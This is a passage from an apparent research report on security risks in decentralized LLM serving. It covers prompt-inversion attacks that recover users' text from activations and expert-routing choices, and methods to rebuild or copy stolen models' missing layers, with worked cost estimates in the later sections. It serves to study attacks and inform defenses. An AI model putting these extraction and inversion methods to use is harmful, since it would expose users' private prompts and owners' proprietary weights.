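Expert splitting divides the weights much less evenly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. The first three of its 61 layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks. The other 58 each have one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight per token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025).

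Zhang and Su's component counts show where the weights are. One expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million weights. Multiplied by 256 experts and 58 layers, that is 654 billion, or 97% of the model. Everything else comes to 17 billion:

- 11.4 billion in attention;
- 2.6 billion in the shared experts;
- 1.9 billion in the embedding table and output matrix;
- 1.2 billion in the first three feed-forward blocks;
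- 0.1 billion in the routers.

Suppose eight operators each hold 32 of the routed experts in every layer. Each operator then has 82 billion weights, or 12% of the model. At 16 bits per weight, these take up 163 gigabytes, which is too much for a volunteer's machine. A 24-gigabyte GPU could hold at most about 270 of the 14,848 routed experts, or 1.8% of the model.

An expert host receives full-width token vectors that are already normalized, but not the other experts' outputs or any attention weights. If the router used all experts equally, a single expert would process about 3% of the tokens at its layer. An operator with 32 experts in every layer would handle, on average, one of the eight expert calls for each token at each layer. Over 58 layers, nearly every token would pass through its machine.

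By contrast, the machine that runs attention and routing sees every token at every layer, as well as what goes into each expert and what comes out. It has only 2.5% of the weights, even if it also runs the shared experts and the model's input and output layers. At 16 bits, these weights take up 34 gigabytes, so they fit on one data-center GPU. The owner could therefore run this machine and leave the rest of the weights to strangers. No stranger would then have any attention weights, but whether that protects the model depends on how much it would cost to rebuild them.

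This arrangement would be slow. With machines 50 milliseconds apart, sending each token's vector to the experts and back at 58 layers would add 5.8 seconds per token.

The concentration of weights in the experts also makes pipeline stages unequal in size. Zhang and Su describe DeepSeek-V3 divided into 16 stages, mostly of four layers each. The first stage has 14 billion weights, the last has 12 billion, and the 14 in between have 46 billion each. One operator could therefore hold 2% of the model and its neighbor 7%, even though both run four layers.

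### How an operator can read the prompt

However the network splits the model, operators receive activations, which reveal the user's text. The Petals developers warned only about the servers with the first layers. One might expect the text to be harder to recover deeper in the model, after dozens of layers have mixed each token with the ones before it.

In principle, even activations from deep layers reveal the exact prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in models of this type, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations, and it presents an algorithm that recovers the prompt from them.

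*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed how one operator could recover prompts sent to a large model. The operator does its work honestly but records the activations it receives and analyzes them later. The attack assumes that the operator knows all the earlier layers, as anyone would with an open model.

The attack works because each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The operator can try every possible first token, run each through the earlier layers, and keep the one whose activation matches the recording. It then does the same for the second token, and so on. For a prompt of 100 tokens and Llama-65B's vocabulary of 32,000, this would take 3.2 million trials.

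Qu and colleagues reduced the work in two ways. They first searched for input vectors that would produce roughly the recorded activations, keeping each vector close to the embedding of a real token. The ten tokens nearest each vector became the candidates for that position. A smaller language model then suggested ten more that would fit the text so far. This left at most 20 candidates per position, or 2,000 trials for the whole prompt.

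They tested the attack on airline reviews, with Llama-65B's 80 layers divided equally among five participants. The first participant was the user, so the attacker could hold any of the other four positions:

| Layers before the attacker | Tokens recovered | Names and other key terms recovered in full |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| 32 | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| 48 | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

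Placing the attacker 48 layers deeper in the model reduced the share of tokens recovered by less than six percentage points. In a separate test with four participants, the last one recovered 88.4%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. The mistakes can still matter, as in one review where the attack reproduced nearly all of the text but changed the flight number JP650 to "pp250."

Simple defenses worked poorly. Petals compresses activations to 8 bits to save bandwidth, and Qu and colleagues found that the attack remained highly accurate at that precision. At 4 bits the attack recovered much less, but the model's text also became much worse. Adding strong random noise to the activations still let the attacker recover 79.5% of the tokens.

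### When the other layers are secret

The assumption that the attacker knows the earlier layers wouldn't hold for a proprietary model. Qu and colleagues consider such models unsuitable for this kind of network because participants have to hold part of the weights. If an owner used one anyway, an operator would know only its own stage.

That doesn't protect the prompts either. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, point out that an operator can also join as a client. It sends its own prompts through the network and records the activations that arrive at its stage. It then trains a small classifier to match activations to tokens, and applies it to other people's activations to infer their tokens.

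The method works because each activation depends far more on its own token than on earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence with "dog" changed to "cat". After one layer, the activations differed much more at the changed word than at any later word. Activations for the same token therefore tend to cluster, even in different sentences.

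With unlimited queries, the attacks recovered more than 90% of the text, even when the attacker's prompts came from a different kind of source than the victim's. With few queries and no sample text, accuracy was typically above 50%. Early layers were more vulnerable than later ones. The models included versions of Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, which are far smaller than Llama-65B, so the figures may not carry over to a frontier model. The attack needs little computing power. Huang and colleagues used it to test Talaria in 2026 with a six-layer classifier trained for ten passes over the data.

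Morphing the weights probably wouldn't stop this attack. It changes the activations, but the operator that receives them also receives each new transform for that boundary. If the operator keeps the transforms instead of deleting them, it can convert new activations back to the older form and continue using the same classifier.

An attacker may also have a public model similar enough to the secret one to train an attack on. Dai and colleagues studied a scenario in which a company fine-tunes an open model on private data across six stages, with a malicious operator running the third. The attacker didn't have the fine-tuned weights, so it trained its attack on activations from the original public model. In a test with GPT2-XL, it recovered 62% of the private email addresses exactly. The attack took place during training, but an operator serving a fine-tuned version of an open model could try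 the same approach.

### How much of the text leaks

Token accuracy can make a leak look more complete than it is. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, attacked a small GPT-2 model halfway through its 12 layers and recovered 94.2% of the tokens, but only 13.7% of the 32-token passages in full. Scattered errors would produce about this result. If each token independently had a 94.2% chance of being right, all 32 would be right about 15% of the time.

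A passage recovered with errors can still reveal what the user wanted to hide. Politis and Pappas tested a defense that blends each activation with a decoy from an earlier batch. The defense reduced exact recovery of passages to 1.5% or less, but the attacks still recovered 48% to 66% of the names.

The results also depend on the kind of text. A simpler version of their attack recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and every token in a set of artificial clinical notes that all followed fixed templates. The attacks in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) also worked on long prompts, of up to 4,112 tokens.

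The stored attention keys and values are another source. Some designs scramble them in memory so that someone who copies them can't use them. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on one such defense, KV-Cloak. After the researchers calibrated the attack with a 2,048-token prompt of their own, it recovered every token from the scrambled values, though not always in the right position.

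In a mixture-of-experts model, even the router's choices of experts can reveal most of the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) shows this for gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer. For each token, the router picks four experts in every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of text and the matching lists of experts. Given only the lists for new 32-token passages, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens.

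This is possible because the information from each layer's choice of experts adds up. Picking four experts out of 32 allows 35,960 combinations, or about 15 bits of information per layer. Some combinations are much more common than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the 24 layers together provide at most 206 bits per token. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Much of the remaining information overlaps between layers or reflects the context, but the total is clearly large enough to include the token's identity.

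The operator of the routing machine doesn't need this attack, because it already has the activations. The attack is more useful to outsiders who can see which machines are active but can't read the encrypted traffic between them. If each expert ran on its own machine, the pattern of traffic would reveal the router's choices, but it would reveal less if each machine held many experts. An expert host sees only the choices that involve its own experts, and Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test how much text could be recovered from such a partial record.

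### The operator's view in each split

The first three rows of the table are for the Llama-sized model with eight operators. The last two are for DeepSeek-V3, with the routed experts divided among eight operators and everything else on a separate machine.

| Split and operator | Weights held | Activations seen | Architecture learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, middle stage | 12.1% | Every token's full vector, throughout its ten layers | Design of its own layers, and probably of the rest |
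| Pipeline, first or last stage with the embedding table or output matrix | 13.6% | The same for its own layers; the first also sees all the text, the last the answer | The same, plus the vocabulary size |
| Tensor, one-eighth of each matrix | 12.5% | Every token's full vector, usually at 160 points across all 80 layers | Essentially everything |
| Expert, 32 routed experts per layer | 12.2% | Full normalized vectors of the tokens sent to its experts, and its experts' outputs | Size of the experts and which layers have them, but not the design of attention |
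| Expert, attention and routing machine | 2.5% | Every token's full vector at every layer, and all expert inputs and outputs | Everything, since the shared experts have the same shape as the routed ones |

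## What it costs to rebuild missing layers by retraining

An operator in an eight-stage network might copy only one stage, about an eighth of the model, or as many as seven. Either way, the operator can try to run the model without the missing layers, borrow layers from a similar public model, or train new ones. In the 2018 experiments on image classifiers and game-playing agents, replacing a single layer often took about 40% of the original training. Researchers have since removed or hidden layers in language models, often for reasons unrelated to theft. How much of a model's ability remains depends heavily on the task.

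### Running the model without the missing layers

Because each layer only adds a correction to the running vector, a language model often still works to some extent if someone deletes a layer and passes the vector straight to the next one. Developers do this to make models smaller and faster, and call it layer pruning. Early results were favorable to a thief who is missing some layers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ShortGPT, a pruning method from 2024, kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20% to 30% of its layers. Later work raised the figure to over 90% with a short round of fine-tuning.

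Those scores came mainly from multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to rank the given answers and can score well by luck. WinoGrande, for example, offers two answers per question, so random guessing gets about 50% right. Llama 3.1 8B gets about 74% right, so a model that guessed at random would still match 68% of its accuracy.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also tested tasks that require writing. They removed a quarter of the layers from several small models and retrained them on answers the intact models had written to about 90,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B got back to 90% of its original level on multiple-choice tests, but only to 63% when it had to write a solution, a program or a summary. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 60.1%, down from 79.3%. On MBPP+, a programming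 test, it reached only 39% of its original score.

They then retrained all the remaining weights on about 54,000 worked solutions to GSM8K practice problems, going through the data twice. This repair should have suited GSM8K better. The first three rows of the table show the results. The last row is for Minitron, a model Nvidia made in 2024 by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Layers removed | Repair training | GSM8K, intact | After removal | After repair |
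|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 54,000 solutions, twice | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 of 28 | 54,000 solutions, twice | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | 54,000 solutions, twice | 46.1% | not stated | 11.3% |
| Minitron 4B | 16 of 32 | 94 billion tokens, then fine-tuning | about 49% | not stated | 23.9% |

None of these models came close to its original score, but a better method might recover more of it. For Llama, the 90,000 general prompts worked better than the specialized solutions (60.1% against 51.5%). Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the score of a Mistral model with seven missing layers to 28.5%, but the score fell sharply when training went on too long.

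Minitron had far more repair training than the others, but its 94 billion tokens are only about 0.6% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train the Llama 3 models. Shrestha and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive, because Nvidia removed a larger share of the layers than they did, chose the layers differently, and used different repair data and methods. Nvidia also reported better scores after further training on math, code and instructions, which the public version of Minitron hasn't had.

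The damaged models fail at simple steps. In one example, a pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens each laying six eggs a day, but then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. On a test of single-digit sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, accuracy across three model families fell to an average of 29%. After repair, Llama scored about 50%, compared with 60% for the intact model.

Small errors like these matter more in long answers. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will get a 200-step solution right only 13% of the time. Wang and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B and tested its long reasoning on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. Accuracy dropped sharply after they removed a single layer and was near zero with 10% of the layers gone, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, declined only gradually.

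They also varied how many tokens the models could use to think before answering, from 512 to 8,192. Qwen3-8B still did better with more tokens when one layer was missing, but extra tokens hardly helped when two or three were. The other model they tested, s1.1-7B, lost much of the benefit of longer thinking with just one layer missing. Its reasoning often repeated itself, and in one case it wrote over and over that 17 divides the same number.

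Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked examples didn't solve the problem. The larger set helped most when two or three layers were missing, but the gap to the intact model still widened as thinking time grew. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that retraining on a much larger scale would work, but they think it would probably require the original training data.

So a thief who leaves out the missing layers may cheaply get a model that can sort documents or summarize articles, but probably not one that can reason at length. That is a serious loss if the thief wanted the model for its reasoning.

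### Borrowing layers from a public model

Borrowing works best if the secret model is a modified version of a public one. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama on its own data and serves the result through strangers' machines. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so Meta's original layers could probably replace the missing ones with little or no retraining. The thief would lose only the company's changes to the missing layers. The same applies to an owner who has published an early version of a model and wants to keep a later one secret.

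A model trained from scratch has no such relative. Layers borrowed from another model would need the same vector length, and even then they would probably not fit, because separately trained models differ in which numbers in the vector carry which information. The borrowed layers would be much like the mismatched stages that Long and colleagues stitched together, which produced near-random text before retraining. They might be a better starting point than random numbers, but the thief would still have to train them.

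### Training replacements for hidden layers

Some designers of "semi-open" models have tested this attack directly. A company lets customers run most of such a model on their own machines but keeps a few layers in sealed hardware. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which layers to hide. Its system, SOLID, hides a few at the start of the model.

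In the main attack, the thief knows the architecture and can read all the unprotected layers. The thief replaces the missing layers with layers of random weights, sends questions to the complete model, and trains the copy to give the same answers. The training data is 51,000 examples from MMLU and Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The table shows how much of the original score the thief recovered on Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers.

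| Hidden layers | Average of 16 tests | MMLU | GSM8K | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 21.9% | 36.8% | about 0 | 0 |
| All except the first six | 21.8% | 38.3% | 0 | 0 |
| All 80 | 22.8% | 36.5% | about 0 | 0 |
| Last one | 77.9% | 96.7% | 79.6% | 58.6% |

An average of about 22% means that the attack failed. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would earn about that score, and the copy couldn't do math or write programs at all. By this measure, a thief with 78 of the 80 layers did no better than one with none, but a thief who lacked only the last layer got most of the model back. The second row is closest to the position of an operator with a single early stage, who also gets nothing of value from this attack.

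More training examples barely helped against SOLID. With the first layer of the smaller Llama 2 7B hidden, increasing the attack set from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the average from 25.3% to 25.8%. With the last layer hidden instead, the same increase raised the average from 86.5% to 96.9%.

These results suggest that an owner can protect a model well by holding back a couple of early layers, but there are two reasons to doubt that those layers are so hard to rebuild. The first is that 500,000 examples is very little training. At 200 tokens each, they come to 100 million tokens, about a thousandth of what Nvidia used to repair Minitron.

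The second reason is that the thief may have chosen poor starting weights. A layer of random weights adds noise to the running vector, and that noise passes to every later layer. The thief could instead set the final matrices of each new layer to zero. The layer would then add nothing at first, so the model would start out as if the layer were missing, which can be much better. Hiding any one of roughly the first 13 layers of Llama 2 7B kept the average near 20%. Yet Shrestha and colleagues deleted eight layers from a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, and brought it back to 60.1% on GSM8K with brief training. They were free to choose which layers to delete, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the attack on SOLID was far from the best possible.

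Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports hiding early layers. In a simplified transformer with infinitely many layers, if a thief replaces a sufficiently early layer with a randomly drawn copy, the vectors for all the tokens end up as multiples of a single vector, and the text's content is lost. This happens however close the copy is to the original. But in a real model with 80 layers, a nearly perfect copy of one layer would work nearly perfectly, so the theorem can't show how much training a thief needs.

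Other evidence does support the idea that the first layers matter most. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) skipped one, three, five or seven consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. Skipping early layers did severe damage, while skipping the last ones did less. The first layer was also the hardest to replace in the 2018 tests on an Atari-playing agent.

The rule varies between models, though. In Huang and colleagues' tests, only the first pair of layers gave good protection when hidden in Phi-2, while hiding middle layers worked best in the much smaller OPT-350M. Shrestha and colleagues could delete some early layers of Qwen with little effect. An owner would therefore have to test its own model before deciding which layers to hold back.

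### Missing slices and missing experts

With tensor splitting, a thief who lacks one operator's shard is missing a slice of every layer. Martic and colleagues expected such a model to be easy to repair. They cite dropout and the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a small part of a network can perform as well as the whole. But they didn't test whether repair is easy, and since the useful part is spread over all the layers, a thief without one shard will probably lose some of it.

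Refael and colleagues show that removing a small, well-chosen part of a model can severely damage it. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, called singular components, that can be ranked by size. Refael and colleagues removed the largest components from one kind of matrix in a single layer. For some kinds of matrix, removing fewer than ten components raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands. Their method, SLIP, keeps the largest components on a trusted machine and gives the rest to an untrusted one.

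They also removed components from several layers of Phi-2 and tried to repair it by fine-tuning on Alpaca for ten passes, using a method that adjusts only a small number of extra weights. The versions in which the untrusted machine did 92% to 97.5% of the work resisted repair, but exposing more of the model made recovery easier. As with SOLID, this was a small amount of training. The owner had also picked the most important components to hide. An ordinary tensor slice contains whichever heads and neurons one machine happened to hold, so losing it would probably do less damage for its size.

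Missing experts cause a different kind of gap. In DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token in each of 58 layers. If the thief lacked 32 experts in every one of those layers and the router used all experts equally, a token would need at least one missing expert in about two-thirds of them. The thief could have the router pick the next-best available expert instead, so the layer would still work, though less well.

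The damage from losing experts depends on what they did. If the router used some of them mainly for one language or subject, the thief might lose most of the model's skill in that area and little elsewhere. Retraining them is inefficient because each expert processes only about 3% of the tokens. To train every missing expert on a billion tokens, the thief would have to run about 32 billion tokens through the model.

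The gap is far worse for a thief who has all the routed experts but lacks the machine that runs attention and routing. That machine holds only 2.5% of the weights, but without it, none of the 61 layers has any attention. The closest comparison is Long and colleagues' stitched Llama, which had complete layers but still needed at least 60% of the computing it takes to train a new model. A thief with only the experts would not even have complete layers, so an owner who keeps the attention machine may protect a mixture-of-experts model well, though this is an untested guess.

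### Why pruning results don't translate directly into theft

Pruning studies can make theft look too easy because the researchers have the whole model and can look for the layers whose removal will do the least harm. The way they choose makes a large difference. With the same repair data, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 33% of its GSM8K score when Shrestha and colleagues chose seven layers to remove by a standard measure, and 58% when they tested each possible removal before making it. A thief can't choose which layers to go without, because the missing layers are those in whichever stage the thief failed to copy. They will usually be consecutive, and the missing stage could be the first.

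The researchers also use the intact model as a teacher. A thief who is also a paying customer could get written answers from that model too, and so could copy the repair that used 90,000 prompts. Nvidia's engineers, however, could use the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, which gives the student much more information than the chosen token alone. A network doesn't have to reveal those probabilities to its customers.

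In other ways, the same studies make theft look harder than it is. Developers prune a model to make it permanently smaller, so it has to work with fewer layers, while a thief wants the full-size model and can fill the gap with new layers. Minitron's poor arithmetic may partly reflect what a 16-layer model can learn, which wouldn't limit a thief who rebuilds all 32 layers. Most of the repairs also used very little retraining, because Shrestha and colleagues deliberately limited their main experiments to what one GPU could handle.

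A thief may also accept a copy that is worse than the original. A copy with weaker reasoning could still summarize documents or answer customers' questions. But stealing a model is pointless unless the copy beats the best models that anyone can download for free. The better the original is than those free models, the more ability the copy can lose and still be worth stealing. If the original is only slightly better, even moderate damage makes the copy worthless.

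### A worked estimate for ten missing layers

Suppose a thief has 70 of the 80 layers of the Llama-sized model from the previous section, with the embedding table and output matrix. It lacks ten consecutive layers, or 8.56 billion of the 70.6 billion weights. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The owner trained the model on 15 trillion tokens.
- Training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, a common rule of thumb.
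- Each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs 2 dollars an hour.
- The thief knows the architecture, fills the gap with new layers and retrains the whole model, so each token costs as much as it did in the original training.
- The thief already has suitable text, and staff and failed attempts cost nothing.

The original training then took about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4.4 million GPU-hours, and cost $8.8 million. Retraining costs the same per token, so the thief's cost as a fraction of the original is the number of tokens the thief trains on divided by 15 trillion. The last column applies the same fractions to a model that cost $200 million to train.

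| Repair training | Tokens | Share of original | Cost for this model | Cost for a 200-million-dollar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attack on SOLID, at 200 tokens per example | 100 million | 0.0007% | 60 dollars | 1,300 dollars |
| Same number of tokens as Minitron | 94 billion | 0.6% | 55,000 dollars | 1.3 million dollars |
| Long and colleagues' threshold | 1.5 trillion | 10% | 880,000 dollars | 20 million dollars |
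| Typical full recovery in the 2018 tests | 6 trillion | 40% | 3.5 million dollars | 80 million dollars |

The experiments don't show which row is right. The first is almost certainly too low for a copy that can reason. Minitron lost half its layers and kept about half of its GSM8K score when retrained on the second row's budget. This thief is missing only an eighth of the layers and can restore the full depth, so the copy should do better unless the missing layers are especially important. A useful but weaker copy would therefore probably cost somewhere between the second and third rows, which is below the level that Long and colleagues consider safe. Matching the original on long reasoning could cost much more, and the only firm upper limit on that is the cost of training from scratch.

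The thief could save money by freezing the 70 stolen layers and training only the ten new ones. If the gap is in the middle of the model, each token takes about 56% as much computing as training every layer would, because training doesn't have to run backward through the layers before the gap. Training the whole model with a common optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.1 terabytes. Freezing reduces this to about 260 gigabytes plus working space, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. That server could process 94 billion tokens in about 81 days for $31,000. The image classifiers in the 2018 tests didn't recover fully with frozen layers, so the thief might still have to retrain the whole model at the end.

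Good training data could cost more than the computing. If the thief bought all 94 billion tokens as answers from the network itself, at a dollar per million tokens, it would pay $94,000. The owner could notice a customer buying that much text and block the account. A thief that operates the layers next to the missing ones can record the numbers that enter and leave the missing layers. If this lets it learn more from each answer, it would need fewer answers.

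## Copying a missing layer from the activations around it

Retraining on ordinary text is slow partly because the thief can judge the new layers only by the model's final output. A thief who can record the activations entering and leaving the missing stage can instead train a substitute directly to turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. This doesn't require the original training data or running any other layer.

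### The missing stage as a regression problem

Suppose the thief lacks layers 31 to 40 of the 80-layer Llama-sized model. For each token, layer 30 passes on a vector *x* of 8,192 numbers, and layer 40 passes on a vector *y* of the same length. The thief records both for many texts, builds ten new layers, *g*, and adjusts their weights to make the average squared error as small as possible:

*loss* = average over all tokens *t* of ‖*g*(*x*₁, …, *xₜ*) − *yₜ*‖² / 8,192

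The layers contain attention, so the output for one token depends on the tokens before it, and the thief has to keep each text's vectors together and in order. Apart from that, copying the layers is ordinary regression, or fitting a function to examples. Engineers already use this method, called blockwise distillation, to make versions of their own models that are cheaper to run.

The thief learns far more from each token this way than in ordinary retraining. In ordinary retraining, the target is the next word, which is one of 128,256 possibilities and so carries at most 17 bits of information. The recorded *y* gives 8,192 target numbers for the same token. These numbers aren't independent of one another, but they are exactly what the stage should have produced, so the thief doesn't have to trace a wrong word back through 40 later layers. *Pipe-BD* (2023) states more generally that training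 block by block breaks the task into smaller problems and is known to converge faster.

A low loss can be misleading, however. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, divide the error by the size of the original output:

*normalized loss* = MSE(*original output*, *copy's output*) / MSE(*original output*, 0)

MSE is the mean squared error. The normalized loss is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a copy that outputs only zeros. A low loss can be misleading, because layers in a language model mostly pass their input along and add a small correction. If a stage turns (10, 0) into (10, 1), a copy that returns its input unchanged has a normalized loss of 1/101, or about 0.01. To find out whether a copy has learned anything, the thief has to compare the copy's loss with the loss from returning the input unchanged, and then test the whole model.

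### What the copying might cost

Bercovich and colleagues found that about a billion tokens were enough to train their replacement blocks. Under the previous section's assumptions, training ten layers on a billion tokens takes about 36 GPU-hours and costs $71, or 0.0008% of the cost of the original training. Each token costs 12% as much as it would if the thief retrained the whole model. Even with a trillion tokens, the computing would cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

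Collecting the recordings would be harder. Two vectors per token need 33 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a billion tokens take up 33 terabytes. The thief could avoid storing all of this by training on the recordings as they arrive.

The time needed depends on how the thief uses the network. In a test by Borzunov and colleagues, Llama 2 70B ran on three small GPUs with a fast connection. A client generating text got 2.29 tokens per second, so a billion tokens would take nearly 14 years. When the client sent existing text in large batches, the network processed 155 tokens per second, which reduces the time to 75 days. The thief doesn't need newly generated text, so it would choose the second method. But the test's batches consisted of 128-token sequences, and a copy trained only on short passages might handle long documents badly.

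### Who can record both sides

The operator directly before the missing stage sends that stage its input, and the operator directly after receives its output. A party that runs both operators' machines can record the input and output vectors whenever a request passes through, and two separate operators could pool their recordings.

A thief who has already copied layers 1 to 30 needs only one of these positions. They can send text through the network as a client and calculate *x* on their own computer, so they need only *y*, which arrives at the machine running layer 41.

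In Petals, the thief doesn't have to be an operator, because every ordinary client keeps backup copies of the input and output of every stage. The first Petals paper presents this openness as an advantage over commercial interfaces, since Borzunov and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to study and extend the models.

Two other features would help a thief. A client can ask a server to run only some of its layers, so a thief could record a ten-layer stage one layer at a time. Servers also run backward passes for clients who are fine-tuning, and return gradients that show how a change in each input number would affect the result. The thief could train the copy to match these gradients as well.

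So a client who had never held any of the layers could try to copy all 80, one by one. Petals serves public models, so this harms nobody. But a company that reused the design for a secret model would give its customers much better material for imitating it than written answers alone.

### How well copied blocks work

In the largest relevant experiment, Bercovich and colleagues at Nvidia made smaller, faster versions of Llama 70B. For each layer, they trained many alternatives to imitate the original, some with fewer attention heads or a narrower feed-forward block. They trained on public collections of web pages, books and code, not Meta's training data. They report that this stage alone recovered much of the original model's performance.

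The copies don't necessarily work well together, because each was trained on exact inputs from the original model. In the assembled model, a later block receives the slightly wrong output of an earlier copy, which it wasn't trained on, so errors can build up. Bercovich and colleagues therefore trained the assembled model as a whole to imitate the original. The finished models kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy after at most 45 billion tokens of training, or 0.3% of the 15 trillion Meta used. The researchers also report strong results with as few as 4 billion tokens.

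A thief should expect worse results than these. Nvidia had the original weights, and made most of its replacement blocks by trimming the original blocks and then training the trimmed versions. It could also record the activations between every pair of layers, whereas an operator on both sides of a ten-layer stage sees only the activations that enter and leave the stage.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a case that is closer in this respect in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*. They removed a run of consecutive layers, about a quarter of the model, from Llama 2 7B and 13B. They then used only 30,000 text samples to train one small network to turn the vectors entering the gap into the vectors the removed layers had produced. The repaired models kept 93% of their performance on classification tasks and 77% on tasks that required writing.

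Lucky guesses may inflate the classification figure, as in other pruning tests. On the reading test Race-H, a pruned Llama 2 7B with no replacement network answered 1,291 of 3,498 questions correctly, slightly more than the intact model's 1,243. But it got 305 questions wrong that the intact model had answered correctly.

As in other pruning studies, the researchers chose which layers to remove and didn't restore the model's full depth. Their replacement was at most one layer deep, so the results can't show how close a full-size copy would get to the original.

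More recent work uses the same method. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 80% of the training to match activations and the other 20% to predict text. *NanoSD* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers trained blocks separately to imitate the originals, then rebuilt the generator from them without training the whole network. A thief could follow either example, and would probably want the final round of training on text if the copied stage worked poorly with the layers around it.

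### Earlier thefts from split networks

Researchers have also stolen parts of networks in split learning, where a client such as a hospital runs the first layers on its private data and a server runs the rest, as in Alice and Bob's arrangement. The server is the attacker. It sees less than the operators around a missing stage do, because it never sees the inputs to the client's layers.

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) assumes that the server knows the design of the client's layers but has no data. The attack starts with random guesses at the input image and the hidden weights, then improves each in turn until the guessed layers produce the activations the server received. With one hidden layer, the stolen copy classified 97.45% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98% for the original. With six, its accuracy was 63.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the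 original was 71% accurate, while the copy's accuracy fell from 58.03% to 18.54% as more layers were hidden.

In *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023), the server has its own data, 0.1% to 5% as much as the client has, but doesn't know how the hidden layers are designed. It attaches new layers in front of its own trained layers and adjusts only the new ones until the combination gives the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the copy lost.

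| Hidden layers | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.20 | 2.10 | 1.33 |
| Two | 1.09 | 4.78 | 3.49 |

With four hidden layers in a different network, the loss was about 10 points on Tiny ImageNet. The motive Gao and Zhang describe would also apply to a commercial network, since a server operator who copies the client's part can run the service alone and stop sharing the revenue.

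In both studies, the copies got worse as the number of hidden layers grew, which suggests that a long missing stage would be harder to copy than a short one. But the studies used small image classifiers, and an attacker who records the activations on both sides of the gap doesn't have to guess the inputs. The loss in copy quality may be quite different for a language model.

Later research on split learning has mostly focused on attacking the client's data instead. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) treats a stolen copy of the client's layers mainly as a step toward reconstructing that data, and the attacks in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also target private data. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), the attacker starts with a copy of the client's layers and tries to recover text.

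Apparently no one has published a test of the full attack on a large decentralized language model. Researchers could run one without a real network or a secret model. They could take an open model, treat ten consecutive layers as missing, and train replacements using only the activations going into the first missing layer and coming out of the last.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that recovering all the parameters of a billion-parameter model is still impractical, though the risk is greater when attackers can reach parts of the model on distributed machines. A thief who copies a stage doesn't need to recover its parameters, because different weights that compute nearly the same function would work just as well.

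### Copying the output layer through the public interface

The last matrix of a language model is exposed in a different way. It turns a final vector *h* of 8,192 numbers into 128,256 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

*scores* = *hW*

Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same 8,192 rows of *W*. An attacker who collects more than 8,192 varied lists will find that new ones are always combinations of the earlier ones, which reveals the model's width and the space that the rows of *W* span. If the interface returns probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms and subtract the logarithm for one fixed token from each, which gives the differences between the scores. In 2024, Carlini and others recovered the output layer of a production model through its public interface.

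The scores alone don't determine *W*, because *hT* and *T*⁻¹*W* give the same scores for any invertible matrix *T*, as in morphing. But an attacker who also operates the last stage can record *h* and solve for *W* directly, as with any linear layer. So an owner gains little by keeping the output matrix on its own machine if customers can see the full list of probabilities. Returning only the chosen words makes the attack much harder. The output matrix is about 1.5% of the Llama-sized model, and the method doesn't extend to the nonlinear layers inside.

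### Defenses

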